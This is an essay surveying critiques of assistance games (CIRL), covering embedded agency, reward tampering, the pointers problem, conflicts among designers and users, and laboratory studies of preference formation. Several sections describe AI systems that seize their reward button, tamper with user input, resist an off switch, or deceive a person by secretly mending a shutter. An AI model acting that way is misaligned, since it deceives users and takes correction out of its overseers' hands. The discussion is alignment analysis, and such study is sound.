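A news feed can change its user's tastes because the user is part of the physical world, and other things in that world can affect them. Carroll and colleagues added this effect to the model by letting the machine's actions change θ. Other critics think the problem is more basic, objecting that an assistance game draws a sharp line between the person and the rest of the world when no such line exists.

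### The line around the human player

A Cartesian boundary, named after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, is an assumed clean division between an agent and its environment that only defined observations and actions cross. In an assistance game, θ and the human's policy are outside the machine's boundary, and the machine cannot alter them. The machine also treats it as certain that every human action it observes came from the human.

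An earlier model of assistance, by Fern and colleagues in 2014, treated the human as part of the environment. The framework's developers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, made the human a second decision-maker because they wanted to model the human's incentive to teach, and a human modeled as part of the environment has no incentives.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes what such boundaries leave out by contrasting two characters. Alexei, a "dualistic" agent, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy, an "embedded" agent, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no defined inputs and outputs, is too small to store a full model of her world, can modify herself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant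 find dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

Their survey is mainly about designing machines. In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth applies it to people. He argues that many, and arguably most, of the difficulties in working out what people want arise because people are in Emmy's position.

### Playing the game with a toddler

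Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine playing CIRL with a toddler, with the reader in the machine's role. The toddler may be too irrational to count as optimizing anything, or may be pursuing a goal that makes sense only within a confused picture of the world. The reader can also make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions.

Suppose a toddler always picks the last option mentioned. Offered "the red cup or the blue cup", the toddler says blue, and if the order is reversed, the toddler says red. A machine whose human model ignores word order will conclude that the toddler wants the blue cup if it happened to mention blue last. The machine steers the answer unintentionally, since word order makes no difference in its model. A machine that knows about the habit will learn nothing from the answer about which cup the toddler prefers, and the toddler may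 not prefer either.

Even a capable adult could be in the toddler's position when working with a very capable machine. A helper has to be more capable than the person in some respect to be useful, but this difference seems to make the person a poor supervisor. Parents help toddlers by relying heavily on their own judgement of what is good for a child. The machine in an assistance game has only its prior and its human model, and both are built on the assumption that the toddler has a definite θ.

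### The cat on the keyboard

Wentworth imagines an AI that infers what its operator wants from keyboard input. Sometimes a cat walks across the keys, and the AI mistakes the result for the operator's words. Programmers add a filter for cats, which also removes some confusing but important messages from the operator. The AI might also take over the keyboard. None of this can happen in the formal game, where aᴴ is by definition what the human did.

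Designers can account for the cat by including it in the state. Suppose an assistant asks whether to delete some files, and pressing Enter means yes. Deletion is worth 1 if the operator wants it and −1 if not, and the assistant starts with a 10 percent probability that the operator wants it. The operator presses Enter 95 percent of the time when they want the deletion and 5 percent when they don't.

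- **If the assistant assumes the operator presses every key**, Enter raises the probability from 10 to 68 percent, and the assistant deletes the files.
- **If it allows a 20 percent chance that the cat is at the keyboard**, and the cat hits Enter half the time, the probability rises only to 41 percent, and the assistant leaves the files alone.

The second assistant is uncertain who pressed the key, but it still assumes that some set of physical events is all of the operator's output and nothing else. Wentworth argues that no such set exists, so being uncertain about where it is doesn't help. A better device, such as voice recognition, would eventually have a similar problem.

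One commenter disagreed, saying that people can always create a channel and that the problem is that they can't make it tamper-proof. This seems closer to the truth for everyday purposes. Banks and courts manage with passwords and signatures, which are conventions about what counts as a person's decision. But these conventions fail when someone who can forge them has enough to gain, and a capable machine might be in that position.

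### Tampering with the source of reward

Demski and Garrabrant consider an AI whose programmers press a reward button when it does something they like. The AI can earn more reward by seizing the button, called wireheading, than by working out what the programmers want. Guarding the button doesn't remove this incentive, but changing how the AI evaluates its plans does. An AI that predicts future button presses will rate a plan to seize the button highly. An observation-utility agent evaluates the plan with its present utility function, so it won't rate the plan highly unless that function happens to value seized buttons. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) classes CIRL as an example of this second design.

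*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares such designs in a small grid world. A machine is supposed to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. One floor tile sets its reward for diamonds and another sets its reward for rocks, each to +1 or −1, and the machine can flip a setting by standing on the tile. At first the settings wrongly favour rocks, but a visit to the user corrects them. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both tiles to +1 and collects everything. A machine designed like the robot in CIRL treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward. Given the information that the correction is trustworthy, it visits the user and then collects diamonds. It can't tamper with the intended reward, because that reward isn't stored anywhere in the grid.

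However, it may be able to tamper with the evidence. Everitt and colleagues show that such a machine has only one possible reason to influence the user's input, which is to make it more informative, provided that three conditions hold:

- the input doesn't directly affect the state of the world
- the intended reward doesn't depend on the input
- the input reveals nothing about how the world works.

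Even this reason can be dangerous, since it might lead a machine to interrogate the user by force. The first condition also usually fails in an assistance game, because the human's actions affect the outcome as well as providing evidence. For example, pressing an off switch gives the machine information but also stops it, so the machine may have a reason to prevent the press.

The machine's model of the human may not cover tampered evidence either. Everitt and colleagues point out that Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe input that the machine has corrupted. A machine that relies on it could mistake the effects of its own interference for a sincere instruction, much like the robot in Armstrong's propaganda example.

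A machine might instead change the person. Demski and Garrabrant imagine one that gives people a drug that makes them care only about the drug. They want a "stable pointer to value", a way of referring to people's values that gives the machine no incentive to interfere with those values. They regard finding one as an unsolved problem.

### Divided people and unrealized alternatives

Even if nobody tampers with anything, it can be unclear what θ should represent. For example, people have different preferences when drunk. Ignoring drunken decisions may not solve the problem because, as Wentworth notes, people often drink to lower their inhibitions, which suggests that the sober person wanted the drunk one to make some decisions. The next day they may sincerely regret what they did, partly because of social pressure, and then do it again the following weekend.

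Different parts of a person can also pursue different goals at the same moment, as when someone keeps playing a trivial computer game while wishing they were working. An engineer can try to build a machine whose parts all pursue the same goal. To do the same for a person, someone would first have to decide which part the others should agree with. Wentworth sees no obvious reason to think any one part contains the person's "true" values.

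Another of his examples concerns things that never happen. He enjoys a meal more if he didn't have to pass up something nearly as good, and people often resent being forced into a choice they would have made anyway. Suppose a diner orders pasta and gets it, either from an assistant that would have brought whatever the diner ordered or from one that would have brought pasta regardless. The diner may care which assistant it was, but the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends only on the state and the actions taken, which are the same in both cases. Adding the menu to the state doesn't distinguish the cases, because both assistants offered the same menu.

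The reward could distinguish the assistants only if it depended on what each would have done after a different order. The assistant would then have to reason about its own policy as one of the facts that determine how well the diner is doing. Agents that reason about themselves this way are a central difficulty in embedded agency, and the standard game doesn't include them.

### Valuing things that may not exist

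The pointers problem arises even if the Cartesian boundary is real. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, assumes an ideally rational person with a clean boundary and a causal model of the world, which is a network of variables that influence one another. Most of these variables are latent, meaning the person infers them rather than observing them. People see patterns of light and infer trees, cars and other people's happiness. They care about the latent variables themselves. Someone who wants their friends to be happy doesn't just want to believe that they are. But latent variables belong to the person's model, and a more accurate model may not contain them.

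Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose this person believes that tending a grave makes a ghost content, and that a content ghost leaves the house quiet at night:

tended grave → content ghost → quiet night

The person assigns probability 0.9 to the ghost being content if someone tends the grave and 0.2 if nobody does. They expect a quiet night with probability 0.95 if the ghost is content and 0.3 if it isn't. They value a content ghost at 10 and the work of tending the grave at −1, so under their own model the expected value of tending is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and the expected value of neglect is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Their assistant has a better model, in which there is no ghost and a loose shutter causes the noise.

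| How the assistant interprets "content ghost" | What it does | What is wrong with this |
|---|---|---|
| As the person's model describes it | Tends the grave | It relies on a model it knows to be false |
| As quiet nights | Mends the shutter | The person wanted a content ghost, and quiet was only a sign of one |
| As the person's belief that the ghost is content | Mends the shutter secretly | It deceives the person |
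| As nothing at all | Ignores the wish | The person's strongest concern counts for nothing |

Secretly mending the shutter deceives the person very effectively. If nobody tends the grave, one quiet night raises the person's confidence that the ghost is content from 20 to 44 percent, and three quiet nights raise it to 89 percent. An assistant that maximizes the person's own estimate of how things are going would therefore secretly mend the shutter. In an example from Wentworth, an AI asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds. The person gives a low rank to worlds with mass graves in the news, so the AI learns to prefer killings that don't make the news.

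An assistance game assumes an answer to this problem, because both players share one set of states S and the reward function is defined on it. If no state in S includes ghosts, no value of the reward parameter θ represents what this person wants. If some states do include ghosts, the designers have built the person's mistake into the machine's model of the world.

The problem also limits what an assistant can learn from a person's behaviour. A person may value the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, but the assistant can't learn from those choices how much the person values it. Yet an assistant with wider reach than the person might affect those strangers every day.

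Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a partial solution in a review of *The Pointers Problem*. She treats the person as a learner with a rough outline of the world that many detailed theories could fill in. The person's values apply to the outline, and each theory maps back to it, so the values survive when the person changes theories. The assistant would start from the person's values and prior but would do better than the person because it has more information and computing power. This works for someone who cares about water and then learns about molecules. In the ghost example, someone would still have to decide where on the outline a world without ghosts belongs.

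*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows that some concepts are guaranteed to translate between people. Two people, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each person's variable must account for everything the observations have in common, so that once you know the variable, learning one observation doesn't help you predict the other. Alice can then be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if each observation alone determines hers. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do.

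For example, two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the molecules in one part from those in the other. Bob's variable must include any information the two parts share, so it must include the temperature. The content ghost fails the test because after one quiet night the person is only 44 percent sure of it. The person and the assistant also make different predictions, which violates the theorem's first assumption.

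Wentworth and Lorell believe that concepts mostly converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed the possible meanings beforehand, and separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations. It is less clear how many of the things people care about meet the formal conditions. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that work on natural latents has too few precise examples.

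### What a larger state can absorb

Designers can add a lot to the state of an assistance game, including who is at the keyboard, whether the person is drunk, what they believe and which options they had. The human model can then take these facts into account. This is probably enough to handle the cat in most applications.

But each addition to the state moves part of the person out of the player and into the environment. If designers continue until the state determines everything the person does, the human no longer chooses a policy, and the model resembles the earlier one by Fern and colleagues. The machine can still respond to teaching if the designers wrote teaching into the human model, but the theory no longer explains why the person would teach. Designers who enlarge the state must also still decide, from outside the game, which events count as the person's actions, whose wishes θ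 represents when the person is divided, and what the person's concepts refer to.

### The common-sense reply

Rohin Shah replied to Wentworth that a formal theory of these matters may be unnecessary. He argued that useful AI systems will need common sense for most tasks, and that common sense already handles most, if not all, of the difficulties. For example, people ignore what a cat types on a keyboard without first defining an output channel. Shah saw no reason why machines couldn't learn to do the same, since toddlers are often too literal and grow out of it. Common sense also improves prediction, for example by recognizing that someone who says a restaurant gave them "a million packets" of hot sauce did not get a million. Shah thought the remaining problems would be making sure that the AI uses its common sense to interpret instructions and that it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

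Wentworth answered that a machine can infer what a person meant without having an objective that refers to it. If the objective is to satisfy whatever arrives through the keyboard, the machine may correctly infer that a cat typed the last message, but its objective gives it no reason to treat that message differently. Training a machine to predict human approval doesn't obviously help, because the most accurate predictor would simulate a person at a keyboard, along with any cat that might type on it. Shah agreed that such a predictor would be a problem but didn't expect training to produce one, since predicting what the person wants takes much less computation than simulating the room. He called this an empirical forecast and did not claim that it would hold for arbitrarily powerful systems. Wentworth accepted that summary.

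Language models have since confirmed much of the forecast. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, observes that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released that year, generally did what users intended rather than what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Earlier writers had warned that a machine asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building might throw her out. Barnett concludes that specifying human values about as well as an ordinary person could is easier than many researchers expected. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that this is because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing at the start of their training, and so acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early.

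This counts against Wentworth's doubt that machines would pick up human common sense by default. It also makes the pointers problem less pressing for ordinary concepts, since a model that discusses honesty sensibly must have something close to the human concept. Wentworth's point about objectives is harder to test. Barnett explicitly does not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values, and the essay on AI motivations notes that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Models trained on human approval follow instructions well, but good behaviour in ordinary cases is to be expected whether training pointed them at what people want or at what people approve of.

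Barnett also suggests asking a future model whether an outcome is good and using its answers as the value function that earlier researchers didn't know how to write. The model would need a description of the outcome, and it could judge only what the description included or implied. If another AI wrote the description and left out the mass graves, the model could make the same mistake as the person ranking the pictures.

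## Arguments from conflicting interests among designers, users and others

A machine may understand what its user wants and still serve someone else's interests. A travel company's booking assistant, for example, might learn that a customer wants a quiet room near the station and use this to sell them a worse room that pays a higher commission. Two assumptions rule this out: that the human and the machine share a common payoff, which is part of the definition of an assistance game, and that a benevolent designer set up the game. Critics often treat these as one assumption, but either can be false while the other is true.

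### Where the two assumptions enter

A CIRL game has a common payoff because both players share a single reward function, R. If a booking assistant is also rewarded for commissions, which are worth nothing to the customer, the two players have different rewards and are not playing a CIRL game.

The tuple that defines an assistance game has no symbol for the benevolent designer. But before the game starts, someone must choose the reward function R, the set of possible reward parameters, the prior and the human model, and decide who plays H. The 2016 definition calls H "a human or principal", and economists use "principal" for anyone on whose behalf another party acts. The mathematics does not require H to be the person using the machine.

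A travel company can therefore satisfy the common-payoff assumption exactly by taking the role of H. The machine then learns what the company wants and treats the customer as part of the environment, as it does the hotels' opening hours. All the theorems still hold, but their guarantees now protect the company. Under the off-switch theorem, for instance, the machine has a reason to let the company switch it off.

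Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that "if we could characterize the correct reward function, we could program it". This is a fair point about machines, but it assumes that whoever programs them would want to use the correct function.

### Companies with other objectives

*Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*, a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Amos Azaria, objects that fully cooperative games don't exist in real life. A shop's chatbot helps visitors but is there to sell products. A navigation app may send drivers along a particular road to collect data about it, and a home assistant may encourage people to sign up for something. Even a married couple, who share many goals, care to different degrees about each other's careers.

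The example of the married couple shows that two people rarely have identical goals, and the framework's developers would accept this. In the other examples, the conflicting goal belongs to the company that owns the machine. These cases show that companies often choose not to build machines with a common payoff, not that such machines are impossible.

One of Azaria's suggestions for machines with goals of their own is to have them maximize a weighted sum of their own utility and the human's. The same formula can describe a company's choice of reward. Suppose the booking assistant scores each hotel as

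w × commission + (1 − w) × value to the customer

where the company chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1.

| Hotel | Value to customer | Commission | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 10 | 0 | **10** | 5 | 0 |
| Busy | 7 | 5 | 7 | **6** | 5 |
| Remote | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 | **8** |
| **Customer's loss** | | | **0** | **3** | **8** |

Only the machine with w = 0 plays an assistance game with the customer. The machine with w = 0.5 also has to learn what the customer likes, and can use the same methods. Learning more accurately won't recover the 3 points, because the machine has already learned that the customer would prefer the quiet hotel.

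Competition limits the damage in this example. If customers reject any offer worth less than 5 to them, the company earns nothing by offering the remote hotel, so it does best to choose a weight near 0.5 and sell the busy one. The customer still loses 3 points, and a rival can win them over only if they find out that the rival would have booked the quiet hotel.

A mixed reward can also remove the machine's reason to ask permission. Suppose the assistant could add travel insurance that is worth −2 to the customer and earns the company 5. With w = 0.5, adding the insurance without asking scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.5. If the assistant asks, the customer refuses and the score is 0. In the original off-switch game, asking a rational person never lowers the machine's score, but here it does, because a rational customer refuses insurance that would have raised it.

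Hadfield-Menell acknowledges part of this problem in a footnote to his thesis. He notes that even if engineers could define "good" engagement for social media platforms, regulators would still have to get companies to adopt the definition, and someone would have to decide who should write it. He sets these questions aside because engineers don't yet know how to give a machine such a definition. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, since a law can't usefully require companies to build something nobody knows how to build. But it means the framework's safety results apply only to companies that already want to serve their users or have to do so.

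### Builders who mean harm

Criminals have even less reason than companies to build a machine that serves everyone it affects. Near the end of *Human Compatible*, Russell accepts that a method for building safe machines doesn't stop anyone from building dangerous ones. He worries more that villains will give a very capable machine a badly specified goal and lose control of it than that they will get what they want from it. He calls for a political remedy, much stronger enforcement against misuse, and regards the world's record on cybercrime as a bad sign.

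This answer largely concedes the objection. Enforcement against dangerous designs also would not cover a thief who might want an assistance-game machine. With the thief as H, the machine would learn the thief's goals, ask sensible questions about them and accept the thief's corrections. Solving the control problem would then make the crime more likely to succeed. Whether a machine should satisfy malicious preferences at all is a question for moral philosophy.

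### People who mislead the machine

In an assistance game with one human, that person has no reason to mislead the machine about what they want, because the machine will use whatever it learns for their benefit. Once the machine also gives weight to someone else's interests, the person can have a reason to mislead it. The customer in the hotel example could tell the assistant with w = 0.5 that the busy and remote hotels are worth nothing to them. Those hotels' scores would fall to 2.5 and 4, and the assistant would book the quiet hotel, which scores 5.

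Other members of the public can also exploit a considerate machine. Azaria imagines a self-driving car that stops on a highway whenever it predicts that someone is about to cross. People may start crossing highways because of this, and children who don't intend to cross may, for fun, make the car stop.

The 2016 paper suggested extending the framework to groups of people with competing objectives, and researchers from the same Berkeley group, including Russell and Hadfield-Menell, later did so. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) adapt the philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting. They show that when people care much less about their demonstrations than about what the robot does afterwards, every deterministic way of combining the demonstrations either allows only two outcomes, lets one person decide everything, or lets people gain by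 acting strategically.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a cooking robot. Ana values pizza at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. Ben's favourite is curry and Chloe's is soup. The robot cooks whichever dish gets the most votes and breaks ties at random. If all three vote honestly, each dish gets one vote, and Ana gets (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.33, on average. If she pretends to prefer curry, curry wins and she gets 0.4.

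Suppose each person shows the robot their favourite by ordering it for dinner one evening. Lying is then less attractive to Ana, because she has to eat what she orders.

| Ana orders | Value of that dinner | Total if the robot then cooks once | Total if the robot then cooks ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, her real favourite | 0.5 | **0.83** | 3.83 |
| Curry | 0.4 | 0.80 | **4.40** |

If the robot cooks only once, Ana does better by being honest, because pretending loses her 0.1 and gains her only 0.07. Over ten dinners, she gains 0.67 by pretending. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if the robot requires enough demonstrations, no one gains by lying often. But while each person is still ordering for themselves, the robot can't cook for the good of the whole group. With three people, three options and this voting rule, a single demonstration removes the opportunity for manipulation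 in only one ninth of all possible sets of preferences.

A robot can have trouble serving several people at once even when they are all honest. Suppose Ana values pizza at 0.51 and curry at 0.49, and Ben values soup at 0.51 and curry at 0.49. Curry is the best choice for the two of them, with a total value of 0.98. But if both are perfectly rational, Ana always orders pizza and Ben always orders soup, so the robot never sees evidence that either of them likes curry. If it settles on one of the dishes it has seen them order, the total is 0.51 at every meal. Fickinger and colleagues prove that such losses can continue for as long as the robot operates, whereas a single perfectly rational person reveals everything the robot needs to know.

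These results come from small, artificial examples, so they don't show how often people would try to mislead a household robot. In the original framework, the person has an incentive to teach and the machine to learn because they share the same payoff. The examples show that these incentives don't automatically carry over to machines that serve several people. Economists can sometimes restore honesty by charging people for the costs their choices impose on others, but a designer then has to build a payment system as well as a learning machine.

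### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied how to get one party to act for another. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation, but real contracts always have gaps. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed treating a machine's reward function as an incomplete contract, because designers can't anticipate everything the machine will encounter.

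Suppose a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and there is a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to. The worker relies on what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call external structure, which includes the culture and laws that supply a contract's unstated terms. They want researchers to build AI systems that can fill these gaps the same way, by working out what the surrounding community would take the contract to mean.

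An assistance game fills the gaps differently, by having the robot learn, perhaps by asking, that its owner values the vase. If the vase belongs to a neighbour and the owner doesn't care about it, a robot that serves only the owner will break it whenever that saves time. Laws and customs protect the neighbour as well as the owner, and they limit what an employer can tell a worker to do. Incomplete contracting therefore offers a way to take account of people who are not players, which the basic game lacks. But people usually follow these unstated terms partly because breaking them has consequences. A machine will follow them only if its designers make it do so, and the designers may have to be compelled to do that.

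*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea of incomplete contracting to language models. A complete contract for a chatbot would need the correct reward for every possible response to every possible prompt, and there are far too many responses to list. According to the paper, researchers have done little work on what incomplete contracting means for language models.

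### A company, its developers and its users

AI companies have had to decide in practice whose wishes count. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. This is close to the aim of an assistance game, but the Spec divides authority among several parties. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this division, and the table below compares it with the assistance game.

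| Party | Role under the Spec | Nearest equivalent in an assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them | The designer, who is outside the tuple |
| Developers who build applications on the model | Direct their applications within those boundaries | Partly designers, partly principals |
| Users | Direct the model's work, subject to both | The human player |
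| Other people affected | Give no instructions, but the rules on harm protect them | Part of the state |

Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that developers and users can change, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company keeps firm limits only where people need protection. An earlier version of the rules, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), listed protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals and acknowledged that its goals could conflict. When a model refuses a request, the user may not be able to tell whether the rule behind the refusal protects the public, the company or both.

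Developers can also affect what users get without changing the model's goal. Suppose a travel company tells a model to offer only its partner hotels, the busy one and the remote one. The best the model can then do for the customer is book the busy hotel, so the customer gets 7 instead of 10. In the game's terms, the company has removed an action from Aᴿ and left R unchanged. The customer loses the same 3 points as with w = 0.5, even though the model and the customer have the same reward.

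The Spec also treats inferred preferences more cautiously than an assistance game does. OpenAI warns, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants may become paternalistic. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's actual decision. In a CIRL game, the robot acts on its best estimate of θ whenever doing so has the highest expected value. Mowshowitz adds that the Spec requires models to support correction and shutdown, so this duty doesn't depend on a calculation that deferring would benefit the user.

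The Spec extends the logic of assistance games in one respect, by asking models to interpret instructions from developers and OpenAI, including the Spec itself, in the same way as a user's. The written rules then serve as evidence of what their writers intended. However, the Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI admits that they don't yet fully follow it.

A single reward function could still describe this arrangement, for example one that ranks options first by whether they respect OpenAI's boundaries, then by the developer's instructions and then by the user's wishes. But OpenAI chose this ranking, and no one person has these preferences, so the machine can't learn the ranking by watching any one person. An assistance game can describe how a model should learn what a user wants within the limits that OpenAI and the developer set, but it takes those limits as given.

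## Laboratory studies of how people form preferences

A machine can't learn a preference its user doesn't have, even if it serves only that user. In an assistance game, the reward parameter θ exists before the first move, and everything the user does is evidence about it. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested a similar assumption by measuring the same preference in two ways, and the answers often conflict. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on this research to argue that people have several layers of preference, from momentary urges to lasting values, and partly construct them as they act and answer questions. The evidence is strong for some of these effects and weak for others.

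### Prices that contradict choices

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students chose one bet from each pair they were shown and later put a price on each bet separately. In each pair, one bet offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. Students who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one.

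A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives the responses of one student who did this consistently.

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11 in 36, for 1,600 points | 35 in 36, for 400 points |
| Chance of losing | 25 in 36, for 150 points | 1 in 36, for 100 points |
| Average result | 385 points | 386 points |
| His three bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Times he chose it | 0 | 3 |

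If he would trade at these prices, someone could sell him bet A for 500 points, swap it for bet B, which he prefers, and then buy bet B from him for 400. He would end up with no bet and 100 fewer points.

Random error doesn't explain the student's answers well. Suppose he had a single ranking of the two bets and sometimes answered against it, equally often when choosing and when bidding. The chance that he would choose B three times and bid more for A three times would then be at most 1 in 64, which is the chance if every answer were a coin toss. His answers show that such reversals can be systematic, though one student can't show how common they are.

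Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who price a bet start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds, while people who choose between bets have no natural starting point. The size of the prize therefore dominates prices but not choices. They see no need to call this irrational. The effect isn't limited to students. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas and again found reversals, including for bets that lose money on average.

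Ordinary goods produce a similar conflict. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in which students valued a coffee mug. Students who had just been given a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Both groups faced the same choice, since everyone would leave with either a mug or cash. An assistant offered $5 for a student's mug should accept if the lower valuation is right and refuse if the higher one is, but the experiment doesn't show which is right.

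### Wording, timing and memory

In 1981 Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky described two government programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22 percent chose the certain option, under which 400 people would die. The Many Labs project repeated the problem with 36 groups of participants and in 2014 reported the same shift at roughly half the original size.

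Temporary states such as hunger can also affect decisions about the future. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar, if they decided in the late afternoon, when people are usually hungrier, than if they decided after lunch. This was true whatever the delivery time. Being hungry when choosing is a poor reason to want a different snack a week later.

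Other reversals happen only because a decision gets closer. Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose someone gives anything that isn't immediate half weight, and can have 10 on a certain day or 15 the day after. A month ahead, they compare 5 with 7.5 and plan to wait. When the day comes, they compare 10 with 7.5 and take the 10. No single discount factor γ can produce both decisions, because someone using it would compare 10 with 15γ both times. A robot that assumes a single γ may therefore misread what the person wants, since Skalse and Abate proved that even a small error about discounting can badly distort the inferred reward.

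Kanwal and Tran cite evidence of present bias in the timing of tasks, in financial decisions and in whether patients keep to their treatment. The strength of the bias depends on what people are choosing. In a 2015 experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, participants showed very little present bias about money and considerably more about tedious work.

Kahneman also distinguished an experiencing self, which lives through each moment, from a remembering self, which looks back and makes the next decision. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain in total.

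Russell discusses the two selves in *Human Compatible*, and they raise practical questions for his proposal, such as whether a machine planning a medical procedure should minimize the pain or the memory of it. A reward function can include both, since people have to live with their memories. But the participants' choice of the longer trial doesn't show how much each should count, because they may have valued the better ending or just misremembered how much the trial hurt.

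People also give different answers when nothing about the question changes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that participants changed their response to the same scenario about 6 to 20 percent of the time. Random noise could produce that rate, since someone who gives their preferred answer 89 to 97 percent of the time would contradict themselves about as often. But some participants also changed how they decided, taking fewer factors into account over time. An assistant should average out random variation but not real changes of mind.

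### Whether choosing changes what people like

Since 1956 psychologists have also studied whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, participants rank a set of items, choose between two they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Psychologists call the total movement "spread" and have traditionally explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and opinions conflict. On this account, people feel uneasy about having rejected something good, so they come to like it less.

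Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people each rank print A two places above print B, but these rankings contain some error. Accurate rankings would put A four places above B for 75 of them and four places below B for the other 25. Each person then chooses the print they really prefer, and the second ranking is accurate.

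| | 75 people who choose A | 25 people who choose B |
|---|---|---|
| First ranking | A is 2 places higher | A is 2 places higher |
| Second ranking | A is 4 places higher | B is 4 places higher |
| Movement towards the chosen print | 2 places | 6 places |

The average spread is 3 places. The choice didn't cause it, but did reveal which way each person's first ranking was wrong.

Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is incorrect as stated, though its result holds in a particular case. The experiments that accompanied the proof don't depend on it. In the first, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose between the two rankings, and their average spread was 2.20 places. The other half chose after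 the second ranking, and their average spread was 1.75 places, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. In the second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The average spread was 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterward, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The same mistake affected a study of four-year-olds. The children chose between two stickers they had rated equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third with the same rating. They chose the rejected sticker only 37 percent of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made the children like it less. But suppose the children already had slight preferences, with every order of the three stickers equally likely. A child who picks A over B could have any of the orders ABC, ACB or CAB, and C ranks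 above B in two of the three. We should expect about 33 percent to pick B over C, even if rejecting B has no effect.

Later studies corrected for this problem and still found an effect. Psychologists often measure effects by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four corrected studies and found d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected ones. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) analysed 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found d = 0.40, with no evidence that unpublished negative results explained it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group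 about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

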